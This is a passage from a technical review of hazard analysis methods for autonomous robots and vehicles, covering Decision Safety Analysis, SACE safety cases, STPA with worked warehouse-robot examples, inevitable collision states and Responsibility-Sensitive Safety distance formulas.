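To find individual hazards, Ertle uses a hazard identification matrix, then describes each hazard and makes a preliminary estimate of its risk. A matrix for this purpose could, for example, pair properties of what the robot carries with things that may be nearby. The entries here are invented:

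| Carried | Hot surface nearby | Mains electricity nearby | Small child nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin plastic | Fire or toxic vapour | No obvious hazard | Suffocation |
| Water | Steam burns | Electric shock | Slippery floor |
| Sharp object | No obvious hazard | Damaged cable | Cuts |

Analysts can keep the task manageable by combining properties of objects instead of the objects themselves. A household with 500 objects has 124,750 pairs of them, but 20 properties make only 210 pairs, counting each property's pairing with itself. Some dangers need three things at once, such as a hairdryer, a basin and somebody washing their hands in it. Counted the same way, 20 properties make 1,540 combinations of three, which would be tedious but possible to check.

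The same simplification makes the rules more reliable. An engineer could in principle calculate how close a polypropylene bowl can safely stand to a hot plate, since polypropylene melts at about 130°C and ignites by itself at about 350°C. Ertle prefers the rule "Never put something burnable too close to a potential heat source" and would treat the cooking plate as always hot. The robot only has to recognise the bowl and the stove and judge the distance between them. It will sometimes refuse to put a bowl on a cold stove, but the manufacturer can refine the rule if this becomes a nuisance. Ertle feeds such rules into a planner that estimates risk while the robot operates.

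The matrix ensures that analysts consider every pairing of the properties they have listed, but they still have to choose which properties to list. For example, bleach and an acidic cleaner can produce chlorine gas when mixed, but analysts might miss this hazard if their list has only one entry for "cleaning liquid".

### Separating what a robot believes from what it decides

*Decision Safety Analysis* starts from the choices a machine makes, rather than from things in its surroundings as the earlier methods do. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, base it on a causal model in which a machine senses, understands, decides and acts, with barriers along the way to stop errors from becoming accidents.

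A person who operates a machine interprets the sensor data and decides what to do. Companies make such decisions safer through training, procedures and supervision. Conventional software may suggest or make a decision, but it follows rules that programmers fixed in advance, and a person oversees it. An autonomous machine interprets the situation and decides what to do without oversight. Osborne and colleagues conclude that nobody is there to improvise when something unexpected happens, and that safe decision-making is now the job of the engineers who design the machine rather than specialists in human behaviour.

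They also say that an autonomous machine's decisions are not hard-coded, which seems less essential. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was a hard-coded rule, and it was still a dangerous way to decide. Nobody was attentive enough to overrule the software in time.

It is more useful to distinguish understanding (is there an object in the path?) from deciding (what should the machine do about it?). Osborne and colleagues write each hazardous scenario in three parts: what the machine is doing, what is relevant in its surroundings and what it decides. For example, a driverless shuttle approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is coming from the right, and the shuttle enters. Stopping abruptly at an empty roundabout can also be hazardous, because the vehicle behind may run into the shuttle.

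The procedure has five steps:

1. The analysts identify the relevant features of the surroundings from a description of where the machine will operate. An environmental survey is one way to find them.
2. They mark each point at which the machine has to decide and list its options. There are usually few, because a vehicle can only change its speed or direction. They then draw a flow chart of the task that contains these decisions and the yes-or-no questions the machine must answer first.
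3. They combine every option with the actual state of the world and with what the machine believes about it.
4. They judge the outcome of each combination and write the hazardous ones in the three-part form.
5. They look for causes and define countermeasures. This includes a HAZOP, but only of the parts of the flow chart that could contribute to a hazardous outcome.

### A robot approaches a blind corner

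Osborne and colleagues tried the procedure on small robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. The robots open doors and use the lift through the building's management system. In the published example, a robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. The table shows 14 of the 16 combinations in a condensed form:

| Actually there? | Robot believes it? | Continue at current speed | Continue more slowly | Take another route | Stop and wait |
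|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes | No | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but based on a mistake | Safe but inefficient |
| No | Yes | Safe, but a planning bug | Safe, but a planning bug | Safe, but a planning bug | Potentially unsafe sudden stop |
| No | No | Correct | Safe, but a planning bug | Not published | Not published |

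Six safety requirements follow from this table. The robot must account for blind corners when it plans a route, slow to 0.25 metres per second as it approaches one, and give audible and visible alerts. It must also locate the blind corners on its path and not detect ones that don't exist. The building's management system must enforce lower speeds near blind corners.

The last requirement shows why it helps to separate belief from reality. A rule to slow down at blind corners doesn't help a robot that doesn't know it is approaching one, as in the second row. The building can still slow the robot down. But if somebody leaves a bag against a desk, it may create a temporary blind corner that is missing from the building's records. The robot then has to discover the corner itself, for example by detecting that its depth camera can't see as far as usual there. An analyst who only asked how the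 camera could break would probably not have found either measure.

The analysis produced 32 requirements, three for the building and 29 for the robots. For comparison, Osborne and colleagues then carried out a full HAZOP of the same flow charts, which took 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the shorter procedure saves work, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because both analyses used the same description of the robots' tasks. If that description had left out children on a school visit, for example, both analyses would probably have missed them.

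The table also treats the corner and the object as one yes-or-no question, so it has no separate row for a robot that knows about the corner but not the object. Separating the two would give four actual states, four beliefs and four options, or 64 combinations. Ten such features with the same four options would give more than four million. Analysts therefore have to decide which features to combine, just as they have to limit the number of states in a large transition model.

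The method considers one decision at a time, so it is also poor at finding risks that build up over many decisions. The delivery robot that doubled its time in the busy corridor after an update might have made only acceptable choices. Osborne and colleagues plan to extend the method to consecutive and concurrent decisions. They do not yet claim that it works outside the single, fairly controllable building where they tested it.

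For the San Francisco accident, the procedure would have included a decision point after a collision, with staying put and pulling over as options. If the analysts had listed "person under the car" as a feature, the table would have contained the combination that injured the pedestrian, in which the car pulls over while someone is under it and its software wrongly registers no one there. The analysts would have needed to think of a person being under the car, but not of how she got there.

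### From a list of hazards to a safety case

Someone still has to use the results to decide whether the machine may operate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one for an autonomous system. The University of York first published it in 2022 and updated it in July 2026, mainly the part on verification.

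The process has eight stages. Engineers first describe where the system will operate and what it will do there. They can miss hazards if the description isn't detailed enough. For example, if the description of an office only lists "doors", they may overlook that a laser scanner can fail to detect a glass one. If it only lists "people", they may overlook that children are smaller than adults and behave differently.

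In the second stage, engineers analyse the machine's decisions. They break each scenario into steps, identify encounters with the surroundings and build a table of actual states, beliefs and options. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly tell them to consider non-mission interactions, so the Bristol team's idea is now part of the procedure. Hawkins and colleagues leave the machine's belief out of the final description of a hazardous scenario, because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause and a robot that detects an object but still drives into it is just as dangerous.

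In the third stage, the engineers define how the system must behave to make these scenarios acceptably safe. They then turn this definition into requirements for the system's parts, check the design for new failures, plan for what happens outside the intended surroundings and test the result. If they find a new hazard while designing the system, they revise the earlier stages.

One entry in the guidance also corrects a weakness of the 2022 example, which rated a robot's choice to stop and wait at a real blind corner as "safe but inefficient". In a similar table for a robot with an object in its path, Hawkins and colleagues mark the same choice as a possible obstruction hazard. The change matters because the shorter procedure excludes safe outcomes from the closer HAZOP. If analysts wrongly assume that stopping is safe, they may never examine why the robot stops.

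The template for the safety argument includes the claim that the engineers have identified all hazardous scenarios. Elsewhere, Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can specify every scenario for a complex open place such as an urban street. When they explain the claim, they require only that the engineers identify the scenarios "sufficiently". This is more realistic, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

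They recommend independent review and simulation to check the list, and suggest comparing operating scenarios with data from systems already in use. Field data is probably the best check because it can include events that no analyst imagined, but a company launching the first robot of its kind won't have much of it.

### Do the existing methods survive?

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established safety processes still apply but need additions. For example, engineers should still look for single faults that can cause an accident, and remove them or reduce their effects. But these processes lack a way to deal with a machine that makes decisions without a person's understanding of the world. They also need methods for machine learning, in which developers train a system on examples instead of defining its objectives directly.

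McDermid and colleagues therefore add methods to the existing ones. Analysts can use a modified HAZOP to find errors in the machine's representation of its surroundings. Another method, which includes Decision Safety Analysis, helps them find decisions that would be bad even if that representation were perfect. SACE covers the whole system, and its companion process, AMLAS, covers components that use machine learning. Engineers still use failure mode analysis, but they also apply it to failures such as misclassified objects.

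The cases examined so far support this position. Conventional methods covered the automated depot's equipment failures fairly well but largely left out bad plans. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored two ordinary barriers and also changed its software. Abandoning the older methods would have removed useful protection.

"Supplement" may understate the work, because Dogramadzi and colleagues expect the search for non-mission interactions to become the dominant activity in developing a robot. If so, a company that budgets for a few extra meetings after its normal hazard analysis would be badly unprepared. Support for the position also comes largely from one group. Hawkins, Osborne and McDermid wrote the paper on Decision Safety Analysis, helped write SACE and contributed to *The Safety of Autonomy*, so the agreement among these three works is not independent confirmation. Other researchers would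 reorganise the analysis around unsafe control actions, which is a larger change than supplementing it.

### How much depends on the analysts' imagination?

All these methods help analysts decide where to look, but analysts still have to think of the specific hazards themselves, such as the guide dog, the bleach or the person under the car. The trial with the search-and-rescue robot shows how hard this is when they don't know the setting. A better checklist can't fully replace involving a firefighter in the analysis or visiting the building.

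If two teams of analysts search for hazards separately, a company could at least estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way.

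The estimate assumes that the teams find hazards independently. Two teams of roboticists with similar training will tend to find the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimated total too low. Including people with different experience, such as a nurse and a cleaner for a hospital robot, would therefore be better. Even then, the estimate of four is closer to a minimum than a prediction.

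The trials of the survey and of Decision Safety Analysis didn't test completeness in this way, and none monitored a robot in service to see whether it encountered things the analysts had left out. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect manual analysis to become too expensive as robots take on more tasks in more places. They think advanced robots will have to identify new hazards while they operate.

### What changes when the policy is learned?

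Decision Safety Analysis assumes that analysts can draw the decisions as a flow chart. This is straightforward if the software has one module that detects blind corners and another that chooses a speed. But if a company trains a single neural network to convert camera images directly into steering and speed, the network may not store the answer to "Is this a blind corner?" anywhere, and may have no separate step at which it chooses between four options.

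Part of the method still works, because the robot still speeds up, slows down, turns or stops, and analysts can describe these options from the outside. They can judge which would be hazardous at a blind corner and write a requirement to slow down there. But they can't check a belief that the software doesn't represent separately, and a HAZOP of the flow chart would describe how people think about the task rather than how the network performs it. Engineers then have to rely more on testing the robot's behaviour, or use a speed limiter that doesn't depend on the network, such as the building's management system.

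The environmental survey may be more useful for learned policies than for programmed ones. Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that systematic gaps in training data are likely to produce similar gaps in behaviour, and they propose using the survey to decide what the data must contain. If the survey lists people in wheelchairs, for example, the developers know to collect data that includes them.

Using the same survey for both training data and tests creates a new risk. If the analysts forget people lying on the floor, the training data won't include them, so the robot may not recognise them. The tests won't include them either, so the robot will still pass. A team that hasn't seen the survey should therefore write some of the tests.

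## Does treating safety as a control problem help?

Decision Safety Analysis and the environmental survey add to older methods. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer whose work Ertle draws on, wants to replace the theory of accidents behind those methods. In that theory, an accident comes at the end of a chain of failures, and engineers prevent it by breaking the chain. Leveson instead treats an accident as a lack of control, meaning that somebody or something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not.

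### Constraints instead of chains

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the older theory with an exploding tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure people. An engineer could break this chain in several places, for example with a lining that doesn't rust or a screen that catches the fragments.

It is harder to find a component failure in their story about car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The ferries and the anti-theft devices had worked as designed.

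Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers both cases. Its basic unit is a constraint on how the system may behave, such as "a robot must keep a minimum distance from people". Controllers at several levels, from the robot's software up to managers and regulators, have to enforce the constraint. Each controller sends commands down and needs feedback from below on whether those commands are working. In *An Approach to Design for Safety in Complex Systems*, Dulac and Leveson write that accidents happen when controllers do not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or unplanned interactions. Analysts using STAMP therefore look for other causes as well as failures.

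The Tempe crash is a good test of whether treating safety as a control problem helps. The Swiss cheese model already covers the crash's separate weaknesses, and Leveson and Thomas regard that model as another version of the chain. STAMP adds an emphasis on feedback. Uber's supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings, so they had no good way of knowing whether the operators were watching the road. An analyst could call this another hole in the Swiss cheese model, but it is easier to find beforehand in a diagram of commands and feedback, where an instruction without a matching report stands out.

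A controller contains a process model, which is its picture of the world, and a control algorithm, which uses that picture to choose an action. In a robot, the control algorithm is the policy. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show how a wrong process model can cause an accident. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a false touchdown signal. The software registered a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The signal was an expected side effect of unfolding the legs, but the software's requirements left it out.

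### A warehouse robot meets a worker

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from this model. An invented example can illustrate its four steps. A robot carries goods along a warehouse aisle 2.4 metres wide. The robot is 0.8 metres wide and a worker crouching at a shelf takes up 0.7 metres, which leaves 0.9 metres free. The company allows the robot to pass people only at 0.5 metres per second and with a gap of at least a metre. It may pass boxes at 1.5 metres per second with a gap of 0.3 metres. The robot should therefore wait for the worker, but it could pass a box of the same size.

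The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is anything that stakeholders find unacceptable, including a late delivery as well as an injury. Here the analysts choose two hazards: the robot is closer to a person than the minimum distance, and the robot blocks an escape route. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the robot must keep the minimum distance from people".

Leveson and Thomas do not count a state as a hazard if the system has to enter it to do its job, so "the robot is near a person" would not qualify. This partly answers the objection that a service robot is hazardous for its whole working life. But somebody still has to choose the minimum distance between the robot and a person, a threshold like the one Voos and Ertle use.

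In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. A shift manager sets speed limits and can close aisles. Fleet software assigns deliveries to the robots. Each robot's planning software then controls the motors to make the robot pass, wait or reverse. Scanner readings go back to the planning software, and reports of near misses should go back to the manager. If nobody collects such reports, the analysts can see the gap as soon as they draw the diagram.

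The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. The command "pass" can be unsafe in all four ways:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot doesn't pass the worker when it is blocking a fire exit and the alarm has sounded | Blocked escape route |
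| Given | The robot passes while the worker is less than a metre from its path | Too close to a person |
| Wrong time or order | The robot starts to pass before the worker has finished stepping aside | Too close to a person |
| Wrong duration | The robot stops passing too soon and turns back into the middle of the aisle while the worker is still beside it | Too close to a person |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete". This is plausible, but a complete set of types doesn't guarantee a complete list of unsafe actions, because the analysts still had to think of the fire alarm and the worker stepping aside.

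The first two rows can also conflict. If the alarm sounds while the worker is crouching in the aisle, it is unsafe for the robot to pass and unsafe for it not to. STPA reveals the conflict but provides no way to rank the two dangers. The designers might avoid the choice by letting the robot reverse, or by forbidding it to wait in front of a fire exit.

The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the planning software classifies the crouching worker as a stack of boxes, making its process model wrong. It applies the rule for boxes, finds enough room and passes at 1.5 metres per second. The worker stands up, steps back and gets hit. The scanner measured the distances correctly and the motors executed the software's commands.

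A wrong picture is only one possible cause. The software might identify the worker correctly but use a minimum distance that somebody has reduced to speed up deliveries. Its picture might be half a second out of date, and the robot travels 0.75 metres in that time. Or the software might correctly tell the robot to wait, but the robot slides on a wet floor. So that analysts consider all these causes, Leveson and Thomas tell them to describe the actual situation in the third step and wait until the fourth to consider errors in the software's picture.

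The company then derives requirements from the scenarios. It could demand better recognition of crouching people, or it could limit the robot to 0.5 metres per second and require a metre of clearance around every object in aisles where people work. The second measure takes more time but works even when the classification is wrong.

Beginners often get stuck on the fourth step, constructing scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to do this, to help them and to make gaps easier for reviewers to find.

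### Mobile robots analysed with STPA

Dulac and Leveson used an early version of the method to design a robot that would waterproof and inspect the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. One hazard was that the robot could tip over when its arm reached out. A very heavy base would prevent this, but workers could not push the robot out of the way in an emergency, and it would do more damage if it hit something. A wider base would exceed the 1.1-metre limit in the crowded hangar. Dulac and Leveson therefore suggested stabilising legs that fold out.

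The legs introduced new unsafe actions. The software might fail to extend them before the arm moves, or fold them in while the arm is still out. Dulac and Leveson turned these possibilities into constraints during the preliminary design, when changes are much cheaper than later. This is an advantage over a failure mode analysis that cannot start without a list of parts.

*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) analyses a robot arm on a wheeled base. The base drives itself between tasks and stands still while an operator guides the arm to pick something up. When the operator drills a row of holes, the base follows sideways. The operator has their back to the base, so if the software also let it move forwards, it could creep towards them unnoticed.

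The analysis also showed that a safety stop can hide other faults. Suppose the base has the wrong position signal and is in the wrong driving mode. If it comes too close to somebody, the safety stop halts it, but the operator sees a motionless robot with no sign of either fault. Both faults can reappear when the stop ends. In the three-state model, the stop would count as a return to the safe state, although the causes of the hazard remain. Adriaensen and colleagues recommend a clear signal at the operator's position, and suggest locking the arm during a safety stop so that the operator can tell the stop from the ordinary stationary mode.

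Even this small analysis involves many combinations. It covers only the software that drives the base. That software's process model has six variables, such as whether the operator is close and whether the safety stop is on. Five variables have two values and one has three, giving 96 combinations. Checking each of four commands, both when given and when not given, against every combination makes 768 cases. The published table has 33 rows, some of which cover several cases. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination for every controller would require a formal model-checking program.

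Baumgart and Punnekkat's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* analyses driverless vehicles that carry rock around a quarry. A central system normally controls the fleet, but a person can take over a single vehicle by remote control. The paper identifies 15 unsafe control actions in this handover alone. For example, the central system might release a vehicle when nobody has asked for it, and the vehicle could then move with nobody controlling it.

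### Why researchers went back to states

STPA still begins from hazardous states. An analyst could write an unsafe control action as a transition in the three-state model: (safe, robot passes within a metre of the worker, hazardous). STPA mainly changes how analysts find the transitions. They examine commands and the reasons for them instead of asking how each component could break.

Baumgart and Punnekkat found that treating safety as a control problem leaves gaps when several machines work together. Analysts consider one command at a time, so they can miss combinations of commands and cascading failures. The control diagram also doesn't record each machine's state, so analysts could miss a case where the central system registers that a person is driving a vehicle while the remote control registers that the central system is driving it. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding a model of the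 machines' states, for example a Petri net. Analysts could use it to check whether the machines' records agree, whether apparently correct messages can leave the machines waiting for each other forever, and whether the machines can still reach a safe state.

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between circles. Each circle stands for a condition, such as "scanner working", and a bar between two circles stands for an event, such as "scanner fails". When the event occurs, the token moves to the next circle. In a stochastic Petri net, the delay before an event can be random, so a computer can simulate the system many times and count how often it reaches a particular condition.

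Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues (2023), in *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task*, studied two robots that carry dangerous chemicals around a laboratory where people also work. Using STPA, they found 29 unsafe control actions, such as driving too fast on a slippery floor or failing to update the route when the surroundings change. But STPA is purely qualitative, so they went back to a state-based model to estimate how often the robots would collide with something. They built a stochastic Petri net and simulated four years of operation a million times, which gave about 0.00184 collisions per hour, or one every 22 to 23 days.

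This figure provides very little information about the robots' decisions. The net includes failures of the motors, scanners, communication systems, control cards and batteries, and any one of these failures counts as a collision. Each robot's communication system fails at a rate of 0.0009 per hour, and the combined rate of 0.0018 per hour for the two robots makes up about 98% of the collision rate. In practice, a robot that loses contact might just stop.

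Driving too fast on a slippery floor, by contrast, has no rate in the model. Bensaci and colleagues acknowledge that they left out causes other than component failures, and they recommend that future work include every unsafe control action. That would require estimating how often the software takes each unsafe action, which depends on its policy and surroundings, as it did for the delivery robot. The combination therefore produces numbers, but not yet for the hazards that are the main reason to use STPA. Bensaci and colleagues also limited the study to two robots because a larger net would be hard to understand and evaluate. Other researchers have combined STPA with a state machine that leads from hazards to losses.

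### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, their method, STPA, found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. A controlled experiment partly supports the claim about finding causes but contradicts the claim of lower cost.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recruited 21 students at the University of Stuttgart and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group applied fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA, each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or a device that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The groups rotated the methods so that each system was analysed with all three. The students had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

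| Average result | Fault trees | Failure mode analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness between STPA and the other methods were statistically significant (p = 0.001 against fault trees and 0.021 against failure mode analysis). The differences in time were also significant. The students reported no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use. STPA took 23% longer than failure mode analysis and produced 36% more requirements, which seems worthwhile if the additional requirements are useful.

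Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's first measure may not show which method missed the fewest dangers. It divides the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. The averages add up to exactly 100%, so either the groups hardly ever found the same requirement or the total counts duplicates more than once. The second explanation seems likelier, since all three methods covered the same systems. In that case, the measure only shows which method produced the longest list.

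The second measure avoids this problem, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements partly with a list of control flaws from Leveson's own book, which may favour STPA. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each group handed in one joint report per task, or nine reports in all. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner warn that students may not represent professionals, and none of the three systems has to navigate among people. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners write more software requirements, but only weak evidence that STPA would make a warehouse robot safer.

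### Too many causes to check

A longer list of unsafe control actions can be a burden to analyze. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) found 45 for an underwater vehicle. The number of possible loss scenarios grows with every combination of causes, so they wrote only one or two for each action, 60 in total. If they had considered 25 possible causes for each action, they would have had 1,125 scenarios to check.

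STPA offers limited help in deciding which causes to address first. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, so analysts cannot drop an unsafe action because it is unlikely or because a safeguard exists. They can rank the results by how serious the loss is, but for a warehouse robot a large share of them would lead to the same loss, an injured worker, so a company with a limited budget would still need some estimate of probability.

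The list may omit other dangers entirely. Leveson and Thomas note that a control diagram typically leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close objects are or how fire spreads. These matter a great deal for a robot that might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Analysts can include "the surface is hot" as a context for the command "put down", but only if they think of it. An environmental survey would help them do so, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

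### What if the machine changes itself?

Baumgart and Punnekkat say STPA essentially suits a static system made as a single unit. A robot that changes its own settings may no longer match the diagram the analysts examine.

Diemert and Weber's extension responds to this objection. They divide a self-adaptive machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. Each change is then a control action, and analysts can examine it in the same four ways as any other command. Suppose the warehouse robot raises its own speed limit at night, when the aisles are empty. The managing system might fail to lower the limit when people arrive, raise it in an occupied aisle, lower it too late, or end a temporary restriction too soon.

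Analysts can also use the extension to decide what to look for, based on how much freedom the managing system has. The system may make only changes that don't affect safety, choose from settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions, or choose from settings that are safe only in certain conditions. In the most demanding case, the machine has to check new settings itself while it operates. The robot's higher speed limit is safe only in an empty aisle, so analysts have to consider whether the robot's information about who is in the aisle could be wrong or out of date.

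Diemert and Weber applied the extension to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and the underwater vehicle. In one vehicle scenario, a sensor starts taking readings more slowly. The managing system has inaccurate information about how speed affects the sensor's accuracy, so it chooses a speed that is too high, and the vehicle collects bad data. An analysis of the sensor alone would probably have missed this, since the danger comes from how the vehicle responds to the slower sensor.

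The reply works for changes the designers have planned for. But the analysts still have to draw the managing system in advance, and Diemert and Weber's version assumes a particular software architecture. It would not obviously cover a warehouse where robots from different companies come and go. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI controllers, and likewise leaves for later work systems that redesign themselves or have no single controller. Diemert and Weber have not tested whether their extension finds more hazards than ordinary STPA, or whether two teams using it would reach similar results.

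Software updates are easier to include because the company that releases them is also a controller. Analysts can list "release the update" as a control action and mark it unsafe if nobody has checked how the new policy changes the robot's routes. The company would still need another method to estimate the new accident rate.

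## Can a state be called safe by the actions still open to it?

STPA can show that "pass" is an unsafe command when a worker is too close to the robot, but somebody still has to choose the minimum distance. Control theory, the mathematics of steering moving systems, offers a way to calculate that distance. A state is safe if the machine can still take at least one sequence of actions that never leads to a collision. If every sequence eventually leads to a collision, the state is an inevitable collision state.

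A defender of the three-state model could adopt this definition, because then an update that changes only the policy would not change any state's label.

### Inevitable collision states

Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, defines it formally. Let s be the robot's present state, φ a complete sequence of controls from now on, Φ the set of all sequences the robot can physically carry out, and φ(s, t) the state it reaches at time t. Then s is an inevitable collision state if and only if

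∀φ ∈ Φ, ∃t such that φ(s, t) is a collision state.

The state s is safe if at least one φ never reaches a collision state. Steven LaValle's textbook uses the same idea in *The region of inevitable collision*, with the example of a vehicle heading for a large wall at 100 km/h from two metres away. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. In the three-state model, it is merely hazardous, like the car sliding on ice towards a pedestrian.

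The way out can end in a path that the vehicle repeats indefinitely, rather than in a stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) looks for such periodic paths.

To stay out of inevitable collision states, a robot generally has to consider its own momentum and the future movements of everything around it, over an unlimited period. Fraichard checked five robots that had worked in crowds against these three conditions. Four were tour guides whose software treated moving people as stationary. The fifth, an automated wheelchair, accounted for people's movement but ignored collisions beyond a certain time. None met all three conditions, yet none had noticeable problems with collisions. Fraichard conjectured that the people had done all the avoiding, and that the robots could have hit somebody in a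 crowd of blind people. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible. If it is true, a robot's clean record is partly a result of how pedestrians behaved around it.

The definition is closely related to reachable sets, which contain every state that a system can get into from a given start. Neogi's backward search, described earlier, finds the states from which a system could reach a hazard. To apply the definition, engineers need the smaller set of states from which the system cannot avoid a hazard. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) find this set by enlarging the obstacles in the space of the robot's possible states. Their example algorithm covers only static surroundings.

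A suitable controller can keep the robot inside the set of remaining states forever. Mathematicians call such a set controlled invariant, and the largest one without collisions is the viability kernel. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations of this kernel are either overly conservative or give no proper guarantee, and it achieves safety for all time in only two special cases.

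### How much distance does a robot need?

Suppose a robot travels at speed v, takes a time ε to react and then brakes at a rate b, while a person approaches it at speed V until it has stopped. The robot needs a distance of

D = vε + v²/2b + V(ε + v/b).

The first two terms are the distance the robot travels while it reacts and brakes, and the last is the distance the person travels in the same time. This is a special case of a formula that *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

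At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot travels one metre while reacting and another while braking. It stops after 1.5 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres. The robot therefore needs 2 metres if the person stands still and 4.25 if the person approaches. A slippery floor that halves the braking raises these distances to 3 and 6.75 metres:

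| Speed | Braking | Person stands still | Person approaches at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2 m | 4.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 3 m | 6.75 m |
| 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.75 m | 2.25 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 1 m | 3.25 m |

A gap of four metres is enough in some rows and too small in others, although the robot has no fault in any of them. The required gap depends as much on the assumption about the person as on the floor. With good brakes, the faster robot needs 4.25 metres, but it needs 6.5 metres if the person could be running at 3 metres per second, and 5.31 metres if its software might make it accelerate at 1 m/s² during the half-second before it reacts.

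These distances assume that the robot can only brake. If it has room to swerve, it may still be able to avoid a collision from closer, so keeping the distance is sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

They also assume that the person stops when the robot does. If the person keeps walking, a robot that has stopped in time still gets hit. In Fraichard's solution, the robot brakes and then reverses until it matches the person's speed, which takes a distance of (v + V)²/2b. With the reaction time added, that is 4.81 metres here. But the robot must then keep reversing for as long as the person keeps coming, so no distance is enough in a narrow corridor with a wall behind the robot.

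Engineers therefore often settle for what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, which means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. A robot can satisfy this rule by stopping where somebody has no chance of avoiding it, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stricter version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. If the person needs one second to notice the robot and then slows at 1.5 m/s², this adds 2.25 metres and brings the total to 6.5 metres.

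### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) concludes that absolute safety is impossible in traffic. Their model for the company Mobileye, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

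For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 5 m/s². If designers assume the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² (b_max), the rear car must stay about 29 metres back. The distance falls to about 21 metres if they assume a limit of 6 m/s², and rises to about 54 metres if they assume the front car can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle such values, because a higher b_max makes the guarantee more realistic but also makes the car drive more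 defensively. The IEEE 2846 standard now covers assumptions of this kind.

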